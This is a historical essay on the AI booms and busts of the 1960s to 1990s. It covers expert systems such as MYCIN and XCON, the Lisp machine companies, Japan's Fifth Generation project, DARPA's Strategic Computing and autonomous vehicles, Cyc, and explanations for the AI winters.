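MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so the study is good evidence that MYCIN could match specialists on such cases, but weak evidence that it was better. People had also done part of the job by examining the patients and writing down the findings.

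MYCIN never went into routine use. Yu and colleagues had left open whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost and how the law would treat it. Senator (2026) points out in *Implications for AI Research* that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that diagnoses well may not save much time.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

The best-known commercial expert system, XCON, configured orders for VAX computers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers chose components from a long list, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Technical editors had to check every order and write assembly instructions. Polit recalls in *R1 and Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, that many attempts to automate this work had failed before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon built XCON, which used forward chaining.

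Haigh says the first version of XCON had 480 rules, while Polit counts about 750 in the system that DEC received in 1980. They may have counted different versions, or different kinds of rules. According to lecture notes from Middlesex University, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and was 95 to 98 percent accurate. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported savings of $25 million a year. DEC claimed more than $40 million, but that figure covered both XCON and a related system.

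DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. By then it had grown to about 1,000 rules, and it later reached 2,500, then about 6,200. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train people to do it. Haigh reports that by 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems.

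### Why the rules broke, and why upkeep grew

Researchers called expert systems brittle because they could perform like an expert inside the area their rules covered and fail absurdly just outside it, with no sign that anything was wrong. Suppose a system that diagnoses heating faults is used in July. The boiler is running to heat water for a bath, but the radiators are cold and the pump is silent because the heating is off. The system concludes that the pump has failed and sends for the manufacturer. A person would take the season into account, but the system has no rule about it.

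Adding "the heating is switched on" to rule 1 fixes this case, but it also affects rules 2 and 3 and any other rule that depends on whether hot water is reaching the radiators, so somebody has to check them all. A system with *n* rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rules that might interact. Growing 13-fold, from 480 rules to 6,200, therefore increased the number of pairs 167-fold, from about 115,000 to 19 million. Most pairs in a real system don't interact, but a maintainer does not always know which ones do.

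Rules also become wrong when the world changes, as rule 2 would if the manufacturer brought out a quieter pump. Wright (1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge in XCON changed every year. If the same share of its 6,200 rules needed changing, the staff would have had to revise ten to twelve rules every working day. DEC eventually developed a new rule language for XCON's successor, mainly to make changes easier.

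XCON was still worth its cost. Even if each of the 59 staff cost DEC $100,000 a year, the total of $5.9 million would have been far below the savings DEC claimed. But a company that could expect to save only $500,000 a year would have lost money by hiring six people at that rate, and a shortage of AI specialists was driving up wages. Because of XCON, other companies came to believe that expert systems saved money, although few of them had a problem as large as DEC's.

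### The Lisp machine

Lisp lets a programmer leave the type of a value open until the program runs. Before adding two values, the computer has to check that they are numbers and not, say, lists of words. On an ordinary processor, this check took extra instructions. A Lisp machine stored a few extra bits with each value to mark its type, and its processor could check these tags while adding. The machine also helped programs recover memory they no longer needed, which Lisp programs have to do often.

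Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., two companies that grew out of MIT's AI laboratory, sold Lisp machines, as did Xerox and Texas Instruments. Symbolics delivered its first in 1981. Its early models typically cost around $100,000, and each served one person at a time. By 1988 all makers combined had probably sold only about 7,000 machines.

*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, attributes their difficulty to Moore's law, commonly stated as ordinary processors doubling in speed every eighteen months. If a special machine runs Lisp five times as fast as an ordinary one and its maker stops improving it, the ordinary machine catches up in about three and a half years. If the maker doubles the special machine's speed every three years, the lead lasts about seven years.

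Keeping up was expensive for a company with few customers. If a new processor costs $20 million to design, a company that sells 7,000 machines has to recover almost $2,900 on each one, while a company that sells 200,000 has to recover only $100.

Better software further reduced the Lisp machines' advantage. Compilers, which translate Lisp into a processor's own instructions, began to pack type marks into spare bits of an ordinary value and to leave out checks they could prove unnecessary. A company called Lucid sold a Lisp that ran on computers from Sun, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and others. By the later 1980s, a basic Sun workstation cost less than $20,000, though one with enough memory for serious Lisp work cost more. lemonodor's *Why Did Symbolics Fail?* (2007) quotes Dan Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, as admitting that Lisp on these machines was "not quite as good as ours, but good enough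 for most purposes". The workstations could also run a growing collection of useful Unix software.

Symbolics' product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal year 1986 to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. The company lost more than $25 million in 1987. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Xerox and Texas Instruments later left the business. Writing at Symbolics in 1991, Withington still maintained in *The Lisp Machine* that "rumors of its death are greatly exaggerated", but the company filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

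Lisp machines failed as products even though the programs they ran still worked. A customer who replaced a Symbolics computer with a Sun could keep using Lisp, and often the same expert-system tools.

### The companies that sold the tools

The press called the leading software start-ups, Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group, the "Gang of Four". According to Phillips, they had raised $72 million between them by 1986. The expert-systems market had sales of $74 million in 1985, so investors were counting on very rapid growth. Forecasts made in 1986 for the whole AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but the actual figure was around $400 million.

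Phillips thinks one of the companies' worst mistakes was selling empty shells. The hard part of building an expert system was finding and writing the rules, and most customers could not do that themselves. They also had few programmers who knew Lisp, and they needed the system to read data from software written in other languages. The start-ups did much of this work for them. Custom work brought in 90 percent of Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986 and still 70 percent around 1990. This was a much less attractive business than selling copies of a program, because a consulting firm has to hire more people to grow.

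Selling finished systems was also risky. Palladian, which sold ready-made business advisers, was struggling to stay in business by 1987. Cutter Information Corp.'s 1990 newsletter *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* reported that the early vendors of off-the-shelf expert systems had failed. Demonstrations could be a poor guide to what customers would get. Software Memories' *AI memories* recalls that Teknowledge's standard example was a wine adviser with about 40 rules.

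Phillips concludes that customers put very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s into actual use. Cutter Information Corp. gives a brighter picture, with several hundred substantial systems and several thousand smaller ones at work by early 1990. Both could be right if companies built many more prototypes than they finished, but a newsletter about expert systems also had a reason to be optimistic. It estimated what vendors in the United States earned from selling tools, in millions of dollars:

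| Type of tool | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainframe | 11 | 22 |
| Lisp-based | 20 | 22.5 |
| Mid-sized, for PCs and workstations | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| Small, for PCs | 11 | 6.5 |
| For one kind of problem | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 67.5 | 80.5 |

The newsletter called its method "less than scientific", and its text puts mid-sized tools at about $30 million in 1989, well above the figure in the table. Mainframe income doubled, which fits the newsletter's account of what buyers wanted. Large companies kept their data on mainframes, where many employees could use a system at once. Vendors that had started with Lisp were moving to C, a more widely used language.

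Cutter Information Corp. declared that "the AI winter is over" and predicted several prosperous years. It also expected the term "knowledge-based systems" to replace "expert systems" by the end of 1990. Aion and AI Corp, the two mainframe vendors it thought best placed, merged in 1992. Two of the Gang of Four were sold, Carnegie Group to the British company Logica for $35 million in 1998 and Inference to another company in 1999. Senator reports that, of the other two, Teknowledge stopped operating around the end of the 2000s and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019.

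### Databases as a test

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which reached the market at about the same time. A relational database stores information in tables, and a user can ask it for all customers in Ohio who owe more than $1,000 without specifying how to find them. Both technologies began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, produced impressive prototypes, and were sold by start-ups with university connections. Relational databases became standard in almost every large organisation, and Oracle, which sells them, became one of the world's most successful companies.

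Overselling alone is therefore a poor explanation for the collapse. Oracle also oversold, and it nearly failed in 1990 after its sales staff booked revenue the company had not yet earned, but its customers kept their databases because they relied on them. Inflated forecasts explain why investors put so much into the AI companies and left so abruptly, but not why so many customers found the product hard to use.

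Haigh's own explanation is that most companies could not build the skills needed to maintain expert systems. Databases also needed specialists, but a clerk can add the millionth customer to a table in the same way as the first, without knowing what else is in it. Adding the thousandth rule to an expert system may require an interview with an expert and may change what hundreds of earlier rules do.

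Databases never depended on special hardware, so the comparison alone cannot show whether expert systems suffered more from the cost of rules or from their early reliance on Lisp machines. The newsletter's figures help separate the two causes. If hardware had been the main obstacle, tools for ordinary computers should have flourished. Mainframe tools did for a while, but they never became as widespread as databases, and income from small PC tools fell by two fifths in 1989, partly because of low prices. Databases also had an easier market, since companies had kept records on computers for decades and already knew they needed to.

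The cost of writing and maintaining rules was probably the main limit on expert systems, but the Lisp machine companies failed mainly because of competition from cheaper workstations. Symbolics would have been in trouble even if expert systems had thrived, because customers could have run them on Sun workstations.

### Business rules

Hand-written rules have not returned as a leading route to human-level AI. Cyc, the most ambitious attempt to write down common sense by hand, continued for decades without producing the general intelligence its founder had hoped for. The systems that now answer expert questions on many subjects acquired most of their knowledge by training on text. So a method can stall for good while other methods continue to make progress towards the same goal.

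Rules have worked well in narrower uses. Banks apply them to loan applications, insurers to claims and governments to benefits. Many of these rules come from a law or a company's own policy rather than an expert's judgment. If a bank decides not to lend anyone more than four times their income, the rule is correct because the bank chose it. Such a system requires less common sense, though people still have to update it when the policy changes.

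Senator describes how part of expert-system technology survived when rule processing became a feature of Oracle and other database systems, which had outsold expert systems. Neuron Data, which had sold expert-system shells for ordinary computers, later became Blaze Software. The credit-scoring company FICO still sells a descendant of Neuron Data's product as software for managing business decisions.

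Modern rule engines also use techniques from the 1980s systems. The later version of XCON's rule language used the Rete algorithm, which records the conditions that the current facts already satisfy. When a fact changes, the engine rechecks only the conditions that depend on it instead of testing every rule again. Drools, a widely used open-source rule engine, was originally built on the same algorithm.

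XCON's original task became a business of its own. Trilogy, founded in 1989, sold software that helped manufacturers' sales staff assemble complicated orders from compatible parts. Phillips counted it among the modern expert-system firms because it built knowledge of a particular kind of problem into its product, although its customers still needed a lot of consulting. Her title comes from a complaint she heard in the industry that once a program worked, nobody called it artificial intelligence any more.

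## Japan's Fifth Generation and the American Strategic Computing Initiative

While companies were selling expert systems and Lisp machines, governments paid for more ambitious work. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that reason. The United States responded in 1983 with DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about three times as much. Neither produced the intelligent machines its planners had promised. But the American programme also funded research on self-driving vehicles, which continued after DARPA cancelled the programme's main vehicle and eventually led to driverless taxis.

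### A computer built for logic

The first four generations of computers used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then chips with many thousands of transistors. For the fifth, MITI wanted large numbers of processors working together on problems of logic. MITI and Japanese computer companies set up ICOT, a research institute in Tokyo. The project had spent about 57 billion yen, or $320 million, by 1994. At its peak it cost 7.2 billion yen a year, roughly a third of 1 percent of what Japan's electronics industry spent on research.

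ICOT chose logic programming, the approach behind the language Prolog. The programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by proving the answer from them. One rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. The computer can then work out that Ann is Cal's grandparent from the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cal's. Each use of a rule counts as one logical inference. A typical workstation managed about 100,000 inferences a second, and ICOT aimed for between 100 million and a billion.

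Logic programming seemed well suited to parallel computers because several rules often apply at once, and each can go to a different processor. But keeping track of every alternative on hundreds of processors is difficult. ICOT's main language, KL1, avoided this with a method called committed choice. Suppose a traveller can reach the coast by a northern or a southern road. Prolog tries the northern road and, if it is blocked further on, goes back and tries the southern one. A committed-choice program checks the start of both roads at the same time, picks one that is open and discards the other. If the chosen road is blocked further on, the program fails, unless the programmer has written extra instructions for the search. ICOT therefore gave up some of the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive for AI.

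By 1992 ICOT had five designs of parallel inference machine, the largest with 512 processors. Their peak speeds roughly reached the low end of the target range. Researchers had also written a theorem prover, a database system and a program for legal reasoning. However, the project produced no machine that could converse in ordinary language, which had been one of its original hopes. Nobody had much reason to buy the hardware because ordinary processors had improved so quickly, as the makers of Lisp machines had found. ICOT gave its software away and spent a two-year extension adapting it to standard Unix computers.

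### The American reply

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford pioneer of expert systems, had campaigned for an American response. He warned that Japan could overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, Haigh recounts in *Communications of the ACM*. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) is the fullest history of what followed. DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its support, and never gave Roland and Shiman complete access to its files. They put the extra spending between 1983 and 1993 at $1 billion, which paid for chips and computer designs as well as AI.

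DARPA's leaders disagreed about how to spend it. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to improve the underlying technology and let uses emerge. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted specific military goals that would persuade Congress and force researchers to deliver. Cooper largely prevailed. The plan of October 1983 had three demonstrations, one for each of the main armed services:

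| Demonstration | Intended ability | Estimated requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle (Army) | Scout 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h and report back | 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second |
| Pilot's associate (Air Force) | Help a pilot with flight systems, navigation and tactics | Monitoring of flight systems about 100 times faster than before |
| Battle management (Navy) | Assess enemy forces, propose plans and simulate the results | 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second |

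Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. The vehicle also had to interpret camera images, which the planners thought would take 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. Existing conventional computers could execute 30 to 40 million. The new computers also had to fit in the vehicle.

These figures rested on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would work on a large scale once computers were fast enough. This was wrong for expert systems. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, points out that the faster hardware arrived but the expert systems did not grow to match it. A faster processor can apply more rules in a second, but it doesn't help anyone write them or notice when two of them conflict. DARPA had paid Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to develop general-purpose expert systems for all three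 demonstrations, but the demonstration contractors increasingly had to write software for their own tasks instead.

Narrower projects did better. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a speech recogniser with a 1,000-word vocabulary and 95 percent accuracy, though it took ten times as long to process speech as a person took to say it. According to Roland and Shiman, a Navy system for monitoring ships' readiness did in 90 minutes what had taken headquarters staff 15 hours. Victor Reis, who was DARPA's director at the time and so not a neutral source, claimed that DART, a logistics program used in the 1991 Gulf War, repaid DARPA's entire 30 years of spending on AI within months.

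### The autonomous land vehicle

In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract for the land vehicle. Martin built an eight-wheeled box about three metres high, with a video camera and racks of computers inside. One program found the edges of the road in the camera's images and calculated the centre line. A second turned this into a path, and a third steered along it.

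At the first public test, in May 1985, the vehicle covered 1,016 metres of paved road near Denver in just under 18 minutes, about walking speed. The camera guided it for 870 metres. For much of the rest, it relied on stored data, which the test rules allowed.

Real roads were harder to follow than expected. The software mistook shadows and asphalt patches for road edges, and in autumn, low sun glinting off pebbles in the surface caused further errors. One method of finding the road assumed the ground was flat. Its replacement handled hills but not curves, and a version that handled both ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

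The schedule also made the work harder. DARPA had planned for university researchers to supply better vision programs, but most of their contracts started after Martin's, some more than a year later. Martin had to pass a series of demonstrations with whatever it could buy or adapt quickly, and its engineers had little time to test experimental software.

The vehicle still improved. In the summer of 1987, it drove itself across open country, choosing its own route and avoiding gullies and bushes. That November, it reached 20 km/h on a road and steered round plastic rubbish bins. The next day, a review panel met at the site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon complained that Martin spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to put on a show. DARPA then dropped the remaining milestones and kept the vehicle only as a test bed for researchers, few of whom used it. The Army had never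 asked for a robot scout and showed little interest in paying for one. DARPA cancelled the programme in April 1988.

Roland and Shiman attribute much of the trouble to this schedule and to DARPA's failure to connect the different projects. The review *ARPA and SCI* argues that the managers mattered much less, because the technology was not ready. Carnegie Mellon's experience with computer vision supports the review. Its researchers had their own vehicle and far less pressure to perform in public, yet as late as 1991 they reported that no single vision system could handle every kind of road. Better management might have produced more useful research, but it probably could not have produced the planned vehicle by 1993.

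Budget cuts had already reduced the initiative when Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987. He compared his approach to surfing, saying that DARPA should wait for a promising wave of technology instead of swimming against the current towards a distant goal. He did not think AI was the next wave, and he cut its funding sharply. The programme's parallel computers had made better progress. By 1988 the Connection Machine, which had 65,536 simple processors, could sustain 2 to 10 billion arithmetic operations a second on large problems. DARPA shifted its emphasis to high-performance computing, mainly for scientific and engineering calculations, and machine intelligence was no longer the defining goal.

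### From Navlab to driverless taxis

Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, Navlab, was a Chevrolet van that carried computers and the graduate students who programmed them. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second. When Martin's programme ended, Navlab continued, and its researchers were free to try methods that DARPA's planners had neglected.

One of these was a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student, trained with backpropagation to turn a coarse image of the road, 30 by 32 points, into a steering direction. It learned from a few minutes of a person's driving. Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so their driving alone would not have taught the network to recover from a mistake. Pomerleau therefore shifted the camera images sideways and calculated the steering correction for each shifted view. A later vehicle, Navlab II, used neural networks and reached 62 miles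 an hour (100 km/h) on the highway. In 1995 Navlab 5, using a different program, steered itself for 98 percent of a trip across the United States, while people worked the accelerator and brakes.

Work outside the United States did not depend on DARPA. In 1987, the year Martin's vehicle reached 20 km/h, a van built by Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove itself at up to 96 km/h on an empty motorway. His program predicted where the lane markings would appear next and examined only those parts of the image, so it needed much less computing. A motorway was also far easier to drive on than the open country in DARPA's plan.

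DARPA returned to autonomous driving in March 2004 with a race across the Mojave Desert for a $1 million prize. No vehicle finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, covered about 12 km of the 229-km course. William Whittaker, whose laboratory had fitted out the first Navlab, led the Carnegie Mellon team. In a second race in October 2005, five vehicles completed a 212-km course, and Stanford's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

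Stanley's lasers could not measure the ground far enough ahead for the car to drive fast. The car therefore took the colours of ground that the lasers had found to be smooth, and looked for similar colours further away in the camera image. It kept updating these colours to adjust to changes in the road surface or the light. This was one way to handle the shadows and changing surfaces that had confused Martin's vehicle.

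The 2005 race came closest to the land vehicle's original target, twelve years after the planned date. Stanley travelled four times the planned distance at an average of about 31 km/h, but it followed a list of nearly 3,000 map points and did not have to do reconnaissance. Carnegie Mellon won the third contest, in 2007, in which cars had to handle junctions and other traffic on the streets of a disused air base.

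Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and in 2009 began its own project, which became the company Waymo in 2016. *ARPA and SCI* suggests that Waymo would not exist without the races. That is plausible, given whom Google hired, although Dickmanns's work shows that other groups could have developed self-driving cars another way.

Even then, forecasts were too optimistic. Discover's *The Road to Self-Driving Cars Is Full of Speed Bumps* lists promises of driverless cars by 2020 from Daimler and by 2021 from Ford, and a British government plan to have them on the roads without a safety attendant by 2021. None of the three deadlines was met. Ford closed its main driverless-car venture in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

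Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, 32 years after DARPA cancelled the land vehicle. Early in 2026, it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and Baidu runs another large service in China. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar, lasers, detailed maps and neural networks trained on a vast amount of driving data. They still operate only in selected areas, and in ambiguous situations they can request guidance from a person at a remote centre.

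DARPA's planners were right that driving would need much faster computers, but they greatly underestimated how much faster. Computers now sold for driverless cars can perform hundreds of trillions of simple operations a second, thousands of times the top of the 1983 estimate, though the comparison is rough because the operations are different. Those computers also run programs that learned from examples to recognise roads, vehicles and people. The expert systems in the 1983 plan could not have done this on a computer of any speed.

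### Cyc

Another response to Japan was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. Its best-known AI project was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started there in 1984. Lenat set out to write something close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed the idea of giving a translation program, but he was interested mainly in the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume every reader already has.

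Cyc's staff entered statements in a logical language, for example that a person cannot be in two places at once, or that dead people do not buy things. An inference engine combined them. If Cyc contained the fact that Mary was in Paris all day on Tuesday, it could reject a record of her signing a form in Boston that afternoon.

The statements soon conflicted, as with "Dracula is a vampire" and "there are no vampires." Lenat's group divided the knowledge into contexts, so that the first statement could hold in the novel and the second in the real world. Only statements within the same context had to be consistent with each other. Somebody then had to decide which contexts applied to a question, a decision that itself often takes common sense.

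Lenat estimated that the encyclopedia would take about 2,000 person-years. After that, Cyc was supposed to contain enough knowledge to learn the rest from books and newspapers, but it never reached that point. When MCC began to break up in 1994, Cyc moved to a private company, which has continued to develop it and license it to paying customers. It has grown to 30 million rules, but people still had to supply or check much of its knowledge.

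Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. Those figures almost certainly describe the whole consortium, which also worked on chip packaging, circuit design and software engineering. Cyc's own staff numbered in the tens. Four hundred people would have completed Lenat's 2,000 person-years of work within five years, well before the 1994 move. Haigh's starting date of 1983 also fits MCC better than Cyc.

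If Cyc had spent half a billion dollars in its first decade, that would be strong evidence that no realistic budget could make hand-written common sense work. Its team was actually much smaller, so it is easier to argue that the project needed more people. But Cyc then had three more decades to reach the stage at which it could learn by reading, and language models got there first without anyone writing the rules.

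### McDermott's forecast in hindsight

McDermott's 1984 worst-case scenario was too pessimistic about both government programmes. The autonomous vehicles did drive, though slowly, and the one DARPA cancelled was working better than ever at the time. Japan completed the Fifth Generation project, and in 1992 MITI began another ten-year computing programme, Real World Computing, which included research on neural networks.

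He was closer to right about the companies, many of which failed or left the business. Money for AI became harder to get in the United States but did not disappear. By 1992 DARPA was funding self-driving vehicles again, this time with the Army's full support, and some of the money went to Navlab.

His last prediction, that researchers would hurriedly rename their projects, was the most accurate. Contractors who had promised general expert systems began to speak of "domain-specific software", and DARPA continued its work on parallel machines as "high performance computing", though the goal of that work had also changed.

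## What the episodes have in common, and what ended them

The table lists the main setbacks in AI from 1966 to the early 1990s. Length is the time until substantial money or interest returned, which usually happened well before anyone reached the original goal.

| Case | Promise | Trigger | What sponsors or customers cut | Length | What ended it | Method that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
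| Machine translation, 1966 | Useful translation in three to five years | Poor output and the ALPAC report | Most US research money for translation | About 20 years | Statistical methods | Another: neural networks |
| Neural networks, late 1960s | Machines that recognise people and translate speech | No way to train several layers; *Perceptrons* | Most American research on them | 17 years from the book to the 1986 revival | Backpropagation, later faster chips | The same, with more layers |
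| Britain, 1973 | General-purpose robots and problem solvers | The Lighthill report and quarrels at Edinburgh | Support at most universities | About 10 years | The Alvey programme, a reply to Japan | Another, and only in part |
| Leading US laboratories, 1970s | Machines able to do any human work by 1980 | DARPA's demand for military results | Open-ended grants | Up to 10 years | Expert systems and Strategic Computing | Not fully reached |
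| DARPA speech research, 1976 | Understanding of connected speech with 1,000 words | A system that met its targets but was no use to pilots | A successor programme | About 7 years | Strategic Computing | Another: statistical models, then neural networks |
| Lisp machines, 1987 | The best computers for AI | Cheaper workstations | Sales | Permanent | Nothing | Another: ordinary computers |
| Expert systems, late 1980s | Specialist advice for most businesses | The cost of maintaining rules | Start-up funding and company AI groups | No recovery as a separate industry | Other business software absorbed the rules | Another: neural networks |
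| DARPA's land vehicle, 1988 | A robot scout by 1993 | Slow progress and little Army interest | The vehicle and much of DARPA's AI budget | About 4 years | New vehicle projects with Army support | Another, for driving |
| Fifth Generation, 1992 | Computers that reason and converse | Ordinary processors caught up | Nothing before the planned end | None | A new ten-year programme | Another: neural networks |

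Neural networks are the only clear case in which researchers later reached the goal with the method that had lost support. In the other cases, they succeeded with a different method or have not fully succeeded yet.

The reason funding returned also affected whether progress lasted. Rivalry with Japan revived AI funding in Britain and the United States in 1983, but much of the money went to expert systems, and the results disappointed within about five years. Machine translation and neural networks recovered because researchers had found better methods, and those recoveries led to lasting progress.

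### Hype, coincidence and overinvestment

Histories often blame the winters on exaggeration. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) attributes the first one to media excitement and experts' false predictions, followed by funding cuts when programs that had solved toy problems failed on real ones. It also claims that ALPAC and Lighthill mainly targeted neural networks, but ALPAC dealt with translation, and Lighthill's main targets were robots and general problem solvers. Exaggeration was common in these episodes, but it doesn't fully explain them, because sellers of relational databases also exaggerated and kept their customers.

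Hendler (2008), in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, argued that the winter of the 1980s needed several conditions at once. Wilson summarises them as follows:

1. The US government had reduced AI funding in the 1970s. The effect took five to ten years to appear because projects that already had approval ran their course.
2. AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and turned to topics where they had made less progress. The field therefore lost credit for its successes.
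3. The hardware needed for AI became much cheaper and easier to own, which upset the existing balance of power in research.

The third condition fits the collapse of the Lisp machine companies. Senator's counts of paper titles give the second some support. Between 1989 and 1993, expert systems disappeared from titles at the main research conference. Researchers may have lost interest in them, but from 1989 they could also submit papers on them to a new, separate conference, which accepted only AI applications in actual use. Up to 12 of its 30 titles in 1989 contained "expert" or "knowledge", as did up to 11 of 16 in 1993.

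The evidence is weakest for the funding condition. By 1984 DARPA had more money for AI than researchers to spend it on, so the cuts of the 1970s did not leave the field short of money just before the crash, though they may have left it short of researchers if laboratories with smaller grants trained fewer students. Hendler also quotes Lighthill to explain the American cuts, but DARPA stopped funding the robot Shakey in 1972, the year before Lighthill's report appeared.

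Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, propose a mathematical model in which a boom can collapse without an outside shock. For each technology, the model tracks supply, demand, investment and market size. Investment creates supply. When supply meets demand, it uses up some of that demand but also attracts more investment. Demand then grows back. Supply keeps arriving after demand has fallen, so investors can overshoot and then withdraw. In a single market, moderate investment settles at a steady level, but investment above a certain rate produces regular cycles.

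Roman and Bertolotti then model ten technologies, each linked to five others. When demand for one grows, the markets for the technologies linked to it also expand, as the transistor created opportunities across the computer industry. These links can make the cycles irregular. In one comparison, the investment rate was a fifth of the rate that starts cycles in a single market. The system was stable, but it became erratic when growth spread between technologies five times as fast. Later booms and busts are generally larger, until demand falls to zero. Tiny differences at the start lead to very different histories, so the model cannot be used to predict when a crash will happen.

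Roman and Bertolotti chose the model's numbers to illustrate its behaviour and did not fit them to data on AI. Their closest comparison with real events is a visual resemblance to the trade in NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, between 2017 and 2021. They recommend sharing knowledge more widely to prevent a bust, but in the full model, spreading knowledge faster makes a bust more likely unless it also makes the network less dependent on a few central technologies.

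The model also has no variable for whether a product works, so it cannot explain why databases survived and expert systems did not. It is most useful for explaining the behavior of investors in the 1980s, who could have put in too much money even if the technology had been sound. It explains little about ALPAC, whose members examined the translations and found them poor.

### How deep the slump after 1987 was

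Haigh's figures in *Communications of the ACM* combine attendance at different AI conferences and show a fall from 1986 to about 1999. Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, charted only the main American conference and found that attendance had been stable since 1995, though far below the peak. Attendance had still not recovered from the previous AI winter by 2008, when Hendler asked whether the field was heading for another.

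These figures probably exaggerate the loss of researchers. The 1986 peak came at the height of the expert-systems boom, when many companies were sending people to learn about the technology. Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI staff left in large numbers for other parts of computer science. But grants became harder to get, which reduced opportunities for graduate students and recent PhDs.

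No one received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for AI between 1995 and 2010. Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy shared it in 1994, and Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, won it in 2011. This gap is weaker evidence of a slump than it looks, because the prize usually recognises work done many years earlier. An even longer gap, from 1976 to 1993, included the whole expert-systems boom. Leslie Valiant's 2010 award, during the later gap, was also partly for a mathematical theory of learning from examples.

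Pearl did his prizewinning work on Bayesian networks in the 1980s. MYCIN could count a symptom twice if two of its rules relied on it. A Bayesian network avoids this by recording which beliefs depend on which others and updating them by the laws of probability. Haigh thinks ideas like this gained support partly because researchers had lost faith in the older approaches. Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, rejected the detailed internal maps used by robots such as Shakey and took insects as his model. By the early 2000s, a company he had founded with his students had sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners.

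### Why successes stopped being called AI

Much of the work continued under other names. Senator lists "decision support" and "optimization" among the terms people used in proposals to avoid mentioning AI, and Toosi and colleagues add "informatics" and "analytics". Companies that had built expert systems began to call the same kind of rules "business logic".

Apart from the stigma, neural-network researchers felt more comfortable outside the field's main American association because symbolic AI dominated it. Their own conference began in 1987 and was much larger than the association's by the 2010s. IBM also used the AI label inconsistently. It had not called its statistical speech research AI, but in 2011 it used the term to promote Watson, a quiz-playing system that relied on statistical matching of phrases.

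The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a problem as AI once it has been solved. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with defining AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". For example, reading printed text was once a central problem in AI, but software that does it became an ordinary office tool.

One explanation is that a task looks less intelligent once people know how a machine does it. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, writes that Kasparov reported signs of an "alien intelligence" when playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, while its builders, who knew how it searched and scored positions, claimed no intelligence for it. Allen (1998), in *AI Growing Up*, suggests that people also play down such successes because they feel threatened, assuming that a machine that plays excellent chess might be more intelligent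 than any person.

People sometimes have good reason to change their minds about whether a task tests intelligence. Chess once seemed a fair test of general intelligence because people who play it well can do many other things. Deep Blue could only play chess, so chess was a worse test than it had seemed. Deep Blue was still an achievement for AI research, since researchers had set out to build a champion chess program and had built one.

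The AI effect makes winters look worse, because people stop counting successes as AI but keep counting the failures. Supporters can make the opposite mistake and credit AI with too much. Menzies lists the personal computer, the mouse and email as "spin-offs" from AI laboratories, but these would be poor evidence of progress towards machine intelligence.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec gave a simpler explanation, arguing that AI made slow progress because its programs ran on weak computers. He wrote that from 1960 to 1990, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second).

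In the 1960s, AI laboratories used machines that cost a few million dollars. By the early 1980s, many research groups were buying $100,000 VAX computers, and a few years later individual researchers had Sun workstations that cost about $10,000. By 1990, a $1,000 personal computer could do the same work. As computing got cheaper, researchers had bought more machines instead of faster ones. After 1990, the power available to each program roughly doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In those years, programs began to read unusual typefaces and take dictation, and a vehicle steered itself across the United States.

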